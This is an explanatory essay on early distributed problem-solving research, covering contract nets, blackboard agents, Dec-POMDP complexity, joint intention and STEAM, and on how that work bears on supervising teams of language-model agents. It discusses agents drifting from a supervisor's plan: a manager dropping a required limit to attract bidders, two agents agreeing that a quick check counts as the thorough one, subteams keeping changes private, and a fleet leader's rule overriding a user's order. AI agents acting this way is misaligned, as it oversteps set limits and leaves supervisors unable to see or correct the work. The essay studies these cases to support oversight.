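# What early distributed problem-solving research teaches about overseeing many cooperating AI agents

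## Distributed problem solving and the supervisor's problem

Distributed problem solving is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several programs can work together on a problem that none could solve as well alone. It took shape in the late 1970s, when cheap processors and computer networks made it practical to link many small machines. Each program is an agent, meaning that it chooses its own next actions toward a goal (the early papers often say "node"). The agents hold different data or expertise, and they exchange messages over links that are slow or costly to use. *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1989 survey by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, names two resulting constraints. The agents' separate results must eventually fit into one consistent solution. And because the agents cannot tell each other everything, each must act on a view that may be incomplete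 or out of date.

The same constraints apply to teams of AI agents that run on large language models and use tools. Such a team usually has a supervisor, the person who answers for its work as a whole. The supervisor has an intended plan, which covers the goals, the division of work and the limits that the whole team should respect. Each agent has a local plan, which is what it currently intends to do, and this soon diverges from the intended plan. Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* gives the example of delivery agents whose routes a dispatcher could plan centrally. Once they set out, the agents meet conditions that nobody knew about during planning. It may then be better for them to change their plans alone, or after exchanging a few messages, than to refer every decision to a coordinator who is slow to reach or sometimes absent. The supervisor's problem is to keep the combined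 changes consistent with the intended plan, even though each change may be sensible by itself and the supervisor sees few of them as they happen.

### Why divide a problem at all

Data often originate in different places. No single sensor can cover a large area, and sending every raw reading to one site could take far more communication than having agents near the sensors interpret the readings and pass on their conclusions. A central site is also a single point of failure, whereas a network that loses one agent can keep working at reduced capacity. Different agents may also have different expertise, such as one in wiring and another in plumbing.

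Speed is another motive, and Durfee shows the possible gain with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose the solution takes n moves and each position offers b possible next moves. A program that searches blindly has to search on the order of bⁿ sequences. If the problem is instead split into a hierarchy of subproblems of fixed size k, each with its own agent, the hierarchy has about logₖ n levels. All the agents on one level work at the same time, so each level takes the same fixed time f(k). The whole job then takes about f(k) × logₖ n, which grows with the logarithm of the solution's length rather than exponentially.

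Few real problems meet the conditions behind this calculation. The solution to one subproblem must not affect any other, there must be as many agents as there are subproblems at the bottom level, and distributing the subproblems and collecting the results must take negligible time. When subproblems are independent, an agent can change its method without affecting the others. The researchers were mostly interested in problems whose subproblems do affect each other. *Report on the Second Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1982) describes two difficulties that distribution creates in those cases. It becomes less clear how to ensure coherent behavior, and the agents' partial views of the world may contradict each other.

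### The vehicle-monitoring task

Vehicle monitoring became the field's standard example. As vehicles move through a region, acoustic sensors pick up some of their noise, with errors, and pass it to agents that each monitor part of the region. Together the agents must produce one map of all the vehicle movements. When a vehicle crosses from one agent's area into another's, each agent has only part of its track, so neither can complete the track alone. The sensors' ranges also overlap, so two agents can check each other's conclusions but may also waste time duplicating work.

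*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes a simulator for this task, built at the University of Massachusetts. An experimenter can vary the arrangement of the agents, the communication channels, the errors in the sensor data and the quality of the agents' knowledge. The Massachusetts group's first experiments, outlined in the workshop record edited by Davis, compared three ways of organizing the agents. In the central organization, one agent did everything. In the lateral organization, four agents exchanged conclusions as equals. The hierarchical organization added a fifth agent, which built the map from the other four agents' reports.

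The simulator also has an "oracle", a component that compares the agents' developing conclusions with those that perfect knowledge would produce. This let the experimenters measure at any moment how far the agents were from the right answer, but a supervisor of real agents has no such tool.

### Blackboards and contracts

Each agent in the simulator is a complete blackboard system, modeled on the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II. A blackboard is a shared store of hypotheses arranged in levels, here running from sensor signals up to vehicle tracks. Specialist routines, called knowledge sources, read hypotheses from the blackboard and write new ones. One routine might combine several sounds into a likely vehicle, and another might extend a track by one time step. New hypotheses lead to goals, which describe results worth producing next. A scheduler rates the routines that could run and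 starts the one with the highest rating. Agents also communicate through knowledge sources, some of which send hypotheses or goals to other agents and some of which receive them. A setting fixes how much weight an agent gives to the goals it receives compared with its own.

This design matters for supervision because the program does not list what the agent will do over the next hour. The agent's actions depend on ratings that change with each signal and message. Someone who had read all of its instructions would know its tendencies but would still have to watch it to find out what it does.

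The contract net, which Reid Smith and Randall Davis developed in the same period, starts from a whole task and divides it. An agent that has a task to assign acts as the manager for that task. In the vehicle example, a manager that needs readings from a wide area could recruit sensor agents to collect them.

1. The manager announces the task. The message describes it in outline, states which agents are eligible (those with a certain kind of sensor in a certain area, say), specifies what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
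2. Eligible agents that are free compare the task with their own abilities and bid. A sensor agent's bid gives its position and its sensing capabilities.
3. After the deadline the manager compares the bids and awards the task to the most suitable agent, or to several if it wants a reserve. The award names the capabilities it wants to use.
4. The contractor does the work, reports progress to the manager and finally reports the result. It may also split its task and become a manager in turn.

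Durfee notes that if no acceptable bid arrives, the manager can repeat the announcement, divide the problem differently or relax the eligibility rules. Relaxing the rules may look harmless, but it can affect the intended plan. If the supervisor required a certain kind of sensor for a reason, a manager that drops the requirement to attract bidders has broken a limit, and nothing in the protocol prevents this.

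The reports in the fourth step are of limited use for oversight because each one travels only one link up the chain. As Durfee and colleagues point out, a manager knows its own contractors but not all of their subcontractors. Two agents can contract out the same subproblem without noticing, because no agent knows how all the work has been assigned. A supervisor who hears only from the top manager would have the same gap in knowledge. This last point is an inference, since the contract net's designers were studying how programs allocate work among themselves.

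Contracting is a form of task sharing, in which an agent with too much to do passes pieces of its problem to others and later assembles their answers. It suits problems that arrive whole and break into nearly independent parts. In result sharing, the agents already have their own parts of the problem because the data reached them already divided, and they help each other by exchanging partial findings. The same job can use both methods, with a contract net recruiting the sensor agents and result sharing then building the map. Task sharing gives the supervisor a record of which agent promised what to whom, but in result sharing an agent may change direction because of a neighbor's finding, without a new assignment that the supervisor could see.

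### Tolerating wrong intermediate results

*Functionally Accurate, Cooperative Distributed Systems*, a 1981 article by Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill, contrasts two kinds of system, and the distinction shaped much later work. In a "completely accurate, nearly autonomous" system, the designer divides the data and the work so that each agent has nearly everything it needs. Agents seldom ask each other for help, and when they do, they expect a finished and correct answer. Keeping every agent's information complete and consistent takes a great deal of communication and synchronization. In a "functionally accurate, cooperative" system, the agents work with the information they have, send each other tentative partial results, and correct errors as they combine them. The system is functionally accurate if its final output is acceptable even though some intermediate results will be wrong.

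Suppose one monitoring agent has noisy data that fit two tracks, one heading east and one heading north-east. Its neighbor sends a tentative track that begins where the north-easterly one leaves off. The first agent now has reason to prefer the north-easterly track and can drop the other, even though neither agent was sure of its own half. The method has also worked in speech understanding, where three linked copies of Hearsay-II reached complete interpretations despite losing some messages. It requires more computation within each agent, because agents that communicate less produce more conflicting results and spend more effort resolving them.

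The approach complicates oversight. Wrong hypotheses and disagreements between agents are a normal stage of the work in such a network, so a monitor that raised an alarm at each one would raise alarms constantly. (A monitor here is a person or program that infers what the agents are doing and compares it with what was expected.) But tolerating errors and disagreements is safe only where agents can recover from their mistakes. Durfee and colleagues contrast vehicle monitoring with air-traffic control, where aircraft should not begin to change course until a plan takes all of their situations into account. Misreading a sound in vehicle monitoring wastes some time, but turning an aircraft on a mistaken assumption may cause a collision. A supervisor can therefore allow more temporary inconsistency when the agents' next actions can be undone.

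### Where the human stood

In most of these designs, the human was a user who posed the task and received the resulting map. According to Durfee and colleagues, human users had also devised every organizational structure in their line of research by 1989 and installed it at the start. The researchers hoped that networks would one day reorganize themselves, but noted that perhaps no single agent would have enough information to recognize that the current organization had stopped working. They did not propose a supervisor to detect such failures.

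One reason is that the researchers took obedience for granted. Durfee and Rosenschein wrote in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994) that early work assumed agents "would do as they were told", since the researchers had programmed the computers themselves. The researchers judged success by how quickly the network produced its map, how many messages it used and how well it withstood failures. Those measures give little sign of whether the agents reached the answer in the way that someone had intended.

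A RAND Corporation project came closer to supervision. At the time, each operator of a remotely piloted aircraft controlled a single vehicle over a continuous radio link. Steeb, McArthur and colleagues (1984), in *Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control*, simulated three surveillance aircraft that changed their formation, spacing or search pattern on command. The aircraft chose a leader among themselves. The leader worked out its own course and sent it to the others, which planned collision-free paths to match. In a second version, with enemy defenses and unreliable communication, each aircraft worked through a ranked list of thirteen activities, with reading messages from the user first and reading commands from the leader second.

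The team ran no formal experiments with these fleets, so the work shows what could be built but not how well a person could supervise it. Each aircraft planned ahead on its own, often to a different point in the future from its neighbors, and Steeb and colleagues found it hard to portray this concurrent activity to a user. In the second version, the leader also had its own rules, one of which changed the fleet to a wide line abreast if it had flown in a vee or in single file for 20 seconds without a contact or threat. Taken literally, this rule would override a user's order to fly in a vee once those 20 seconds had passed. Whether that would be adapting or disobeying depends on why the user wanted the vee.

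### Adaptation and drift

An agent adapts legitimately when it changes its local plan in ways the intended plan leaves open, such as the order of its steps or its choice of method. Plan drift is a gap between what the agents are doing and the intended plan, whether or not any agent has announced a change. A single agent's record may not be enough to distinguish legitimate adaptation from drift.

In the vehicle task, the Massachusetts group guided each agent with "interest areas", ratings that made some kinds of work more attractive to it than others. In an example from Durfee and colleagues, an agent receives data from areas A and B, and a neighbor also covers B. The designers give the agent a stronger interest in A but let it help with B when A offers no work, which is a useful adaptation. But interest areas only bias the ratings, and strong enough evidence in B can outweigh the bias. The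 agent may then duplicate its neighbor's work on B while vehicles cross A unrecorded. If the intended plan called for coverage of A, the team has drifted from it even though the agent followed its rules at every step.

The designers left this latitude on purpose, because an organization that closely fits one situation may suit the next one badly. Durfee and Rosenschein observe that even agents with a common goal can work at cross purposes and distract each other with unimportant tasks. A supervisor who looks only for disobedience will therefore miss much of the agents' drift from their intended work.

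In a talk summarized in the 1981 workshop record, Richard Fikes of Xerox described office work as making and fulfilling commitments, with the listed tasks being only the agreed means of keeping a promise. Applied to agents, this suggests holding them to results and leaving them free to choose the means. But Fikes also held that only the parties to an agreement have the authority to decide what its terms mean. That is risky when the supervisor is not one of those parties. Two agents could agree that a quick check counts as the thorough check the supervisor wanted, and both would consider the commitment fulfilled. An intended plan therefore needs to state which terms the agents may reinterpret and which they must bring back to the supervisor. Fikes also suggested recording each step's goal, who will use its result and how. A monitor could judge a changed step against this record, although Fikes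 proposed it to help whoever carries out the work.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof shows what no arrangement of agents can achieve under stated assumptions, but not how often the problem arises in practice. Simulations can change one condition at a time and, with something like the testbed's oracle, measure the effect exactly. However, they include only the unruly behavior and surprises that the programmer put in. Field systems meet real surprises, but there are none to study from the early period. In 1989, Durfee and colleagues knew of no network of this kind in real-world use.

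Only experiments with human operators can measure how much a person notices and how many agents they can handle. Controlled trials of language-model teams use the systems most like the agents that people now supervise, although a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Reports from companies that run such teams describe failures that no experimenter thought to stage, but these reports seldom include a comparison group, and the company usually decides which failures to publish.

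## Theory: the cost of agreement and the duties of a teammate

The designers of the early networks learned by experiment how much their agents needed to tell each other. Later researchers looked for general answers. Some studied how hard it is to plan for agents that see different things, and how much a message between them is worth. Others worked out what an agent owes its teammates once it has joined a shared effort. None of them tested how a person supervises many agents, so we can only infer lessons about supervision from their work.

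### A model of agents that see different things

The standard model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team that shares one goal while each agent sees only part of the situation. For two agents, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write it as ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, including a known starting state.
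- A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions open to each agent.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward that the team as a whole receives for that step.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of observations that each agent can make, and O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that the agents observe o₁ and o₂.
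- T is the number of steps.

In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays in place. The state is the pair of positions. Each action slightly reduces the reward, so the robots earn the most by meeting as early as possible.

A local policy gives one agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far. A joint policy contains one local policy for each agent. The agents may plan together beforehand, but each then acts on its own observations. The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, each time getting one of two readings and then picking one of two actions. Its policy must cover 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences of readings, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible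 local policies. Two such agents have 2⁴⁰⁹² possible joint policies, a number with 1,232 digits.

Even a method that avoids searching every joint policy cannot always be fast. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000. They studied the problem of deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given expected reward. For one agent that sees the whole state, a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent that sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such problems provably have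 no polynomial-time method. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a large grid with tiles of several types, following rules about which types may be neighbors. In the task, each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, or if both agents saw the same square and named different tiles. The task is hard because neither agent knows which square the other saw. They can be certain of losing nothing only if they both follow one complete, correct tiling agreed in advance. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, 40 random bits are enough to pick the two positions, but the agents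 need an answer ready for each of more than a million squares.

An observer who sees everything but cannot intervene does not make it easier for agents to coordinate. Bernstein and colleagues added a third agent that observes the whole state but has only one action and cannot affect anything, and the problem remained NEXP-complete. A supervisor with a perfect display of the team's work but no way to reach the agents would be in the same position, although the display would help the supervisor judge the outcome.

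### What messages change

Goldman and Zilberstein extended the model with a set of messages and a cost for sending each one. At every step the agents act, observe, and can then exchange messages, which arrive immediately. Each agent therefore needs a policy for communicating as well as one for acting.

If messages are free and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, the agents should share everything they observe at every step. The team then acts as a single decision-maker that sees everything, and planning takes polynomial time. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that when the state stays partly hidden even after the agents pool their observations, free messages reduce the problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same level as planning for one agent with a partial view. The agents must also interpret messages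 the same way. *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* (Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein, 2006) gives the example of NASA's Climate Orbiter, which crashed after its design teams exchanged calculations in metric and imperial units without noticing the difference.

If sending a message carries a penalty, the worst case is again at least as hard as it is without messages. The penalty may be so high that silence is always best, so a method that solved every problem with penalized messages would also solve every problem without messages. Deciding when to send a message is difficult in ordinary cases too. An agent has to estimate what its teammate would do without the message, which depends on observations the agent has not seen. The teammate may also be drawing conclusions from the agent's silence.

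Another of Goldman and Zilberstein's theorems shows that no language does better than plain reports of each agent's observations if those observations together reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty. Robots that exchange coordinates would then gain nothing by also exchanging commitments or instructions. But the theorem applies to agents that already have the best joint policy, so each can deduce the other's next action from its report. Most real teams cannot compute that policy, and a promise lets an agent learn its teammate's next action without deducing it. The theorem also fails when some messages carry larger penalties than others, because a single coordinate may then carry a smaller penalty than a full position and be just as useful.

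### Agreement over an unreliable channel

These models assume that every message arrives, but the coordinated-attack problem does not. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The two generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that the proposal arrived, so general B sends an acknowledgement. B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if it did not, A will stay put. If A acknowledges B's message in turn, A cannot tell whether B received that acknowledgement.

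Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why no number of messages is enough. They write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k. They proved two theorems, which *Common knowledge revisited* presents together. The first is that generals who follow a correct protocol attack only when the attack is common knowledge. The second is that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without them. The generals therefore never attack.

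Few teams need the certainty that the theorems rule out. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, sending five copies of an order leaves a one in 100,000 chance that none arrives. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of agreement that practical systems can often reach, such as a guarantee that everyone will act within a fixed time of each other. The theorems matter most for steps where an agent that acts alone does serious harm.

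The timing of an instruction also matters. Halpern and Moses note that agents can have common knowledge of whatever their designers built into all of them before they joined the system. A limit given to every agent at the start can therefore be common knowledge, but a revision sent later over an unreliable channel cannot. Private notices are also weaker than public ones. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses analyze, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy, but Alice does not know that Bob knows it, because her own might be clean. If their father announces this fact in front of both, each learns that the other knows it, but if he tells them separately, neither learns anything new. Similarly, a supervisor who tells each agent privately about a new limit leaves every agent unsure whether the others will respect it.

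Distributed knowledge is the lowest level on Halpern and Moses's scale. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when someone who knew everything the members know could work it out. Plan drift can begin as distributed knowledge. For example, one sensor agent knows that it has stopped watching area A, another knows that it never watches A, and neither knows that A is now unwatched. Halpern and Moses describe detecting a deadlock as a step from distributed knowledge to someone actually knowing, and a monitor that looks for drift has to make the same step.

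### Messages that a team can do without

Experience with actual problems has been more encouraging than the worst-case proofs. *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) reviews work by Ping Xuan and Lesser, who began with the best plan for agents that know each other's state at every step. Such a plan seems to require a message at every step when separate agents carry it out, but in examples with two agents, the team could drop many of the messages without any loss. Xuan and Lesser then let each agent assume that its teammate was in a statistically likely state, which removed large amounts of communication and made the results only slightly worse. For another class of problems, modeled on Mars rovers, Hala Mostafa reported that it was very hard to find any instance in which the best strategy needed messages.

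Lesser and Corkill suspect that agents usually depend on each other less than their possible interactions suggest, but they know of no formal theory that explains why. The savings also depend on an agent's assumption that its teammate is following a known policy, which lets it do without a report. If the teammate has drifted from that policy, the agent will read the teammate's silence as a sign that all is well. The experimenters counted a message as unnecessary if the team earned nearly the same reward without it, but that message might have been the supervisor's only sign that an agent had left the intended plan.

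### What a reliable promise is worth

*Coordinating Highly Contingent Plans*, by Robert Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, deals differently with the amount of work planning takes. (Claudia Goldman, who worked on the complexity results, is a different person.) The agents first agree on a few commitments, and each then plans its own work around them. In the paper's motivating example, agents A and B each choose between two actions, and the team receives the sum of their rewards.

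- A1 earns 1 unit with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. If it succeeds, it makes B1 possible.
- A2 earns 100 for certain.
- B1 earns 10,000 with 80% probability, an expected 8,000, but only if A1 has succeeded. Otherwise it earns nothing.
- B2 earns 100 for certain.

Judged by its own reward, A should clearly choose A2. B expects no help and chooses B2, and the team earns 200. The other combinations give these expected totals:

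| A's action | B's action | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | B2 | 200 |
| A2 | B1 | 100 |
| A1 | B2 | 100.8 |
| A1 | B1 | 6,400.8 |
| A1 | B1 if A1 succeeded, otherwise B2 | 6,420.8 |

The figure of 6,400.8 comes from a 64% chance of 10,001, a 16% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of nothing. A gives up 99.2 in expectation and B gains 6,300, so an agreement that A will do A1 is worth up to 6,200.8 to the team. Telling B before it starts whether A1 succeeded is worth only another 20, because it saves B from wasting its effort in the 20% of cases when A1 fails.

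To estimate the value of reliability in the example, suppose that A keeps its promise with probability q and otherwise does A2, while B relies on the promise and gets no report. The team then expects 6,400.8q + 100(1 − q). At q = 0.9 this is about 5,771. Making the promise fully reliable would add about 630, while a report on the outcome would add only 28. But if beginning B1 without A1's result lost the team 5,000 instead of nothing, the report would add 1,020 even if A always kept its promise. A supervisor should therefore first make sure that agents keep their promises where failure does little harm, but where an action could do lasting harm, the agent should also check that the promised result exists before starting.

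The two uncoordinated combinations earn the least, so agents do better to agree on a modest plan than to disagree about a good one. But if neither agent starts with any commitment, Goldman and colleagues' procedure leaves them with the modest plan, at 200, because neither gains by changing alone. If they start from a schedule in which A does A1, they settle on the better plan. A supervisor who supplies the first draft of a plan may therefore strongly influence which plan the agents settle on.

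Promises can also be consistent between each pair of agents but impossible to keep together, as when A promises one action to B and another to a third agent, C, but has time for only one. Goldman and colleagues' agents check for this by making a rough plan and seeing which promises they could keep under it. Breaking a commitment also brings them an artificial penalty much larger than the reward directly at stake. The penalty is large partly because a broken promise can disable a whole chain of later actions, and partly because agents plan mostly for futures in which everyone keeps their promises and may have no plan for when someone doesn't.

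### Joint intention

The example leaves open what A owes B if A promises A1 and then finds that A1 cannot work. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intention, from the early 1990s, answers this question. Tambe's 1997 article *Towards Flexible Teamwork* repeats their comparison of ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs, with a convoy, where drivers cooperate to reach a shared goal.

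In the theory, a team has a joint persistent goal to achieve a result p, for a reason q, when three conditions hold:

1. All members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because q no longer holds), they mutually believe that each of them has p as a "weak achievement goal".

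A joint intention adds that the members carry out the action together while mutually believing that they are doing so. The duty to teammates comes from the weak goal. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately discovered that p is over and has committed itself to telling the whole team. In the second case, it can stop working on p but cannot leave without telling the others.

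Tambe's team had seen what happens without this duty. They programmed pilots for simulated military helicopters and wrote the coordination rules by hand. In one failure, the commander ended an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. The same simulation shows what an agent owes its team in each case:

- If the goal is achieved, the agent reports success. Scouts that have finished inspecting the battle position must tell the waiting company, which would otherwise not know that it can advance.
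- If the goal is impossible, the agent reports that before it changes course. A pilot that sees enemy tanks on the route home tells the company to abandon the route, so that all of the helicopters evade the tanks together.
- If the goal is irrelevant, the agent reports that the reason for it has gone. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the way and told nobody, and the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed.

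An agent may have to send more than one message, because it has committed itself to establishing a shared belief and must try again if a message fails to get through. Jennings's 1993 review, *Commitments and conventions*, points out that agents cannot reach mutual belief in the strict sense if delivery or its timing is uncertain, which is the generals' problem again. In practice, the agent's duty is to keep trying, and a designer has to decide when it has tried enough.

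### SharedPlans

Agents can be jointly committed to a result and still choose methods that cancel each other out. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans deals with this by also requiring agreement on the method. In Tambe's summary, a group has a full SharedPlan for an action when its members mutually believe that they all intend the group to perform it and that they will use the same recipe, a set of steps with constraints. For each step, some member or subgroup must also have a full plan. The other members must believe that this member or subgroup has a way to do the step, and must intend that it succeed, but they do not need to know the method.

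Teams usually have only a partial SharedPlan, in which they have yet to choose some steps, find agents for others or establish some of the necessary beliefs. The members then communicate and plan further to fill the gaps.

The two theories lead to similar messages for different reasons. Under joint intention, a scout reports because the team's current activity is over. Under SharedPlans, it reports because it intends the company to attack next and realizes the company can't without the news. SharedPlans requires more reasoning, but the scout can also use it to work out what the report should contain. The company needs the enemy's coordinates to choose its positions, so the scout should send them too.

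Leaving the details of each step to the subgroup greatly reduces communication. But if the supervisor's plan limits which methods the subgroup can use, the supervisor needs to know something about the chosen method, not just that one exists.

### Commitments and conventions

Jennings separates commitments from conventions, which the theory of joint intention combines. A commitment is a pledge to take a course of action. A convention is a rule for when an agent must reconsider a commitment and what it must then do, including whom to tell. Jennings criticizes an early version of SharedPlans, which Grosz and Candace Sidner published in 1990, because it contained commitments but no convention, so it didn't specify when an agent should reconsider or how it should treat the others if it backed out.

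One of Jennings's sample conventions is for teams with limited capacity to send messages. It distinguishes strong dependence, where one agent's goal cannot succeed without another's result, from weak dependence, where the result would help but isn't necessary.

| What happens to the commitment | Whom the agent must tell |
|---|---|
| The agent fulfills it | All agents with related commitments |
| The agent drops it as impossible or no longer needed | Agents that strongly depend on it |
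| The same, while the channel has spare capacity | Agents that weakly depend on it as well |

This table includes a supervisor only if the supervisor's own work depends on the result. An agent could therefore follow the convention and still drop a task without telling the supervisor, who is responsible for the outcome.

For teams with a joint commitment, Jennings proposes a fuller convention called joint responsibility. The agents must reconsider when the objective is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted, or when the agreed plan will not work, cannot go ahead or has gone wrong in execution. If the plan fails, they stay committed to the objective and look for a new plan, first with the same team and then with a different one. They give up the objective only if both attempts fail. This rule is sensible for getting results, but it also lets a team replace its whole method and some of its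 members while every agent does its duty. If the supervisor chose the original method for a reason, replacing it is plan drift.

Reconsidering too often can also hurt performance. Jennings cites experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did better than agents that reconsidered readily. More elaborate conventions became much more useful when the environment was uncertain and changed quickly.

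### When a report is worth its cost

Tambe responded to the helicopter failures with STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork, based on joint intention with some ideas from SharedPlans. The agents must agree before they start a team activity and must tell each other when it ends. But announcing every start and finish would overload the team with messages or, in hostile territory, give away its position. A STEAM agent therefore weighs the expected benefit of a message against these harms.

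Suppose an agent learns that a team activity is over. Let B be the reward for ending it in good order, C꜀ the cost of a message, τ the probability that the teammates do not already know, and Cₘₜ the penalty if the team ends the activity in a disorganized way. If the agent sends the message, the team expects B − C꜀. If it stays silent, the team expects B − τCₘₜ. The agent should therefore send the message when

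τ × Cₘₜ > C꜀.

Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 2 and there is a one-in-ten chance that the teammates missed the event. If the event is passing a landmark, and confusion about it would carry a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for silence is 0.5, so the agent says nothing. If the event is the appearance of a tank, and confusion would carry a penalty of 500, the expected penalty is 50, so the agent reports it.

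An agent may also be unsure whether an event ends the activity. Let δ be the probability that it does, and Cₙ the nuisance of a false alarm. The condition becomes δ × τ × Cₘₜ > C꜀ + (1 − δ) × Cₙ. When δ is low, the agent can send a milder message warning of a threat to the plan. This brings a smaller benefit, but it does not make the team stop work unnecessarily.

In Tambe's tests, agents that used the rule completed their missions with far fewer messages than agents that always reported. But the rule's inputs were rough, since STEAM rated probabilities only as low, medium or high and took costs from knowledge its designers supplied. Pynadath and Tambe later compared STEAM with the best possible policy in a model domain. They found that STEAM tended to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of conditions, and that an oddity in an earlier STEAM team was an example of this.

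For a supervisor, extra messages are a mild fault. Failing to send a needed message is worse, and it can happen because the agent itself estimates the terms of the rule. An agent that does not understand why a change matters will set Cₘₜ too low and stay silent, and its reasoning will look correct by its own estimates.

### What the theorems and logics leave out

A particular team may never meet the worst cases that the theorems describe, and Goldman and Zilberstein identified useful classes of problem that are easy. If neither robot affects the other's movements or observations and the meeting point is fixed, each robot can plan its own best route there, which splits the joint problem into two small ones. A supervisor who fixes the points where agents' work must meet may make coordination much easier in the same way, but this rules out any better meeting point that the agents might have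 found. The theorems don't show how much worse the result would be for a given team.

The logics have a different limitation, because they describe ideal teammates. Pynadath and Tambe's definition of a team assumes members that want exactly what is best for the team, and Tambe notes that the theories are specifications for designers rather than programs to run directly. The theories don't show how often a real agent will notice that a goal has become impossible. If an agent wrongly concludes that a goal has been achieved, its duty is to convince the others, and a team whose members all do their duty will then share the mistake. The duty to report also begins only when an agent believes that something has changed, so it doesn't cover an agent whose interpretation of its task gradually shifts while it still believes it is on course.

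Watching from outside does not fully close this gap. Jennings borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle: people in a park run to the same tree because it has started to rain, while a troupe of dancers might make the same movements as part of a performance. An observer who sees only the movements cannot tell which group is carrying out a common plan, or predict what each will do when the rain stops.

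### The supervisor as a party to the commitment

If the supervisor counts as a party to the team's commitments, then under joint intention the first agent to conclude that a goal is finished or hopeless would have to tell the supervisor as well as the other agents. The agents could not settle the matter among themselves. This duty would also cover changes that a subteam now handles privately. In STEAM, for example, a subteam that reassigns a role after a failure keeps the messages within the subteam.

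The supervisor would have duties too. Often only the supervisor knows the reason q behind a goal, such as a client's wishes. A supervisor who learns that q no longer holds would have to tell the agents promptly, just as an agent would.

In Jennings's account, an agent that asks another for a result can also propose the convention that will govern the commitment. Whether the other agent accepts depends partly on their relative authority. A supervisor could use that authority to require agents to report every change of method, or only changes that affect a stated limit.

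STEAM's rule would give different answers for a remote supervisor than for a teammate. It assumes that agents in the same place see the same things, so τ, the chance that a member missed a change, is often low between teammates. It is usually high for a supervisor who is elsewhere and does not share their sensors. Suppose the route changes, relying on the old one would cause a loss of 10, and the message cost is 2. If the chance that a teammate missed the change is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, so the agent need not tell its teammate. If the chance for the supervisor is 90%, the expected loss is 9, so the agent should report the change. But C꜀ must now include the supervisor's attention, which becomes scarcer with every agent added to the team.

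A team that waited for a person to confirm every shared belief would also lose most of its speed, so a workable convention would require a reply only before steps that are hard to undo. Existing systems provide little evidence of how well this would work. The nearest case that Tambe describes is COLLAGEN, a toolkit based on SharedPlans that Charles Rich and Candace Sidner used to build an assistant for arranging air travel. The person was a partner in the plan, but worked with only one agent and collaborated with it rather than supervising it.

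## Simulations of how much information agents need to exchange

STEAM's agents estimate the value of each message before they send it, but a designer also needs to know how much communication a team needs to function. Researchers began to measure this around 1980 with simulated teams. They restricted what the agents could exchange, or changed the rules for exchanging it, and recorded the effect on speed and errors. No human supervised the agents in these experiments, so any lessons for supervisors are inferences.

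### Speech recognition with three agents

The first experiments on functionally accurate, cooperative systems used three linked copies of Hearsay-II as agents. Each agent received one continuous segment of the audio of a spoken sentence. The agents exchanged only high-level hypotheses, such as a guess at a phrase, not the sound data. Lesser (1991), in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving*, explains that the segments overlapped so that every word lay completely within at least one of them. The routine that checked words against the sound could not work with part of a word. This division was favorable because no agent needed another's raw data to recognize a word.

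According to Lesser and Corkill's 1981 article, the agents transmitted 44% of the high-level hypotheses they generated locally, and the team ran 60% faster than the centralized version. Three machines that divided the work perfectly would have tripled the speed, and by 1991 Lesser was calling the speedup only slight. In both accounts, the agents could solve the problem while sharing a limited part of what they found. When the experimenters made the channel unreliable, performance declined gradually, even with up to half of the messages lost.

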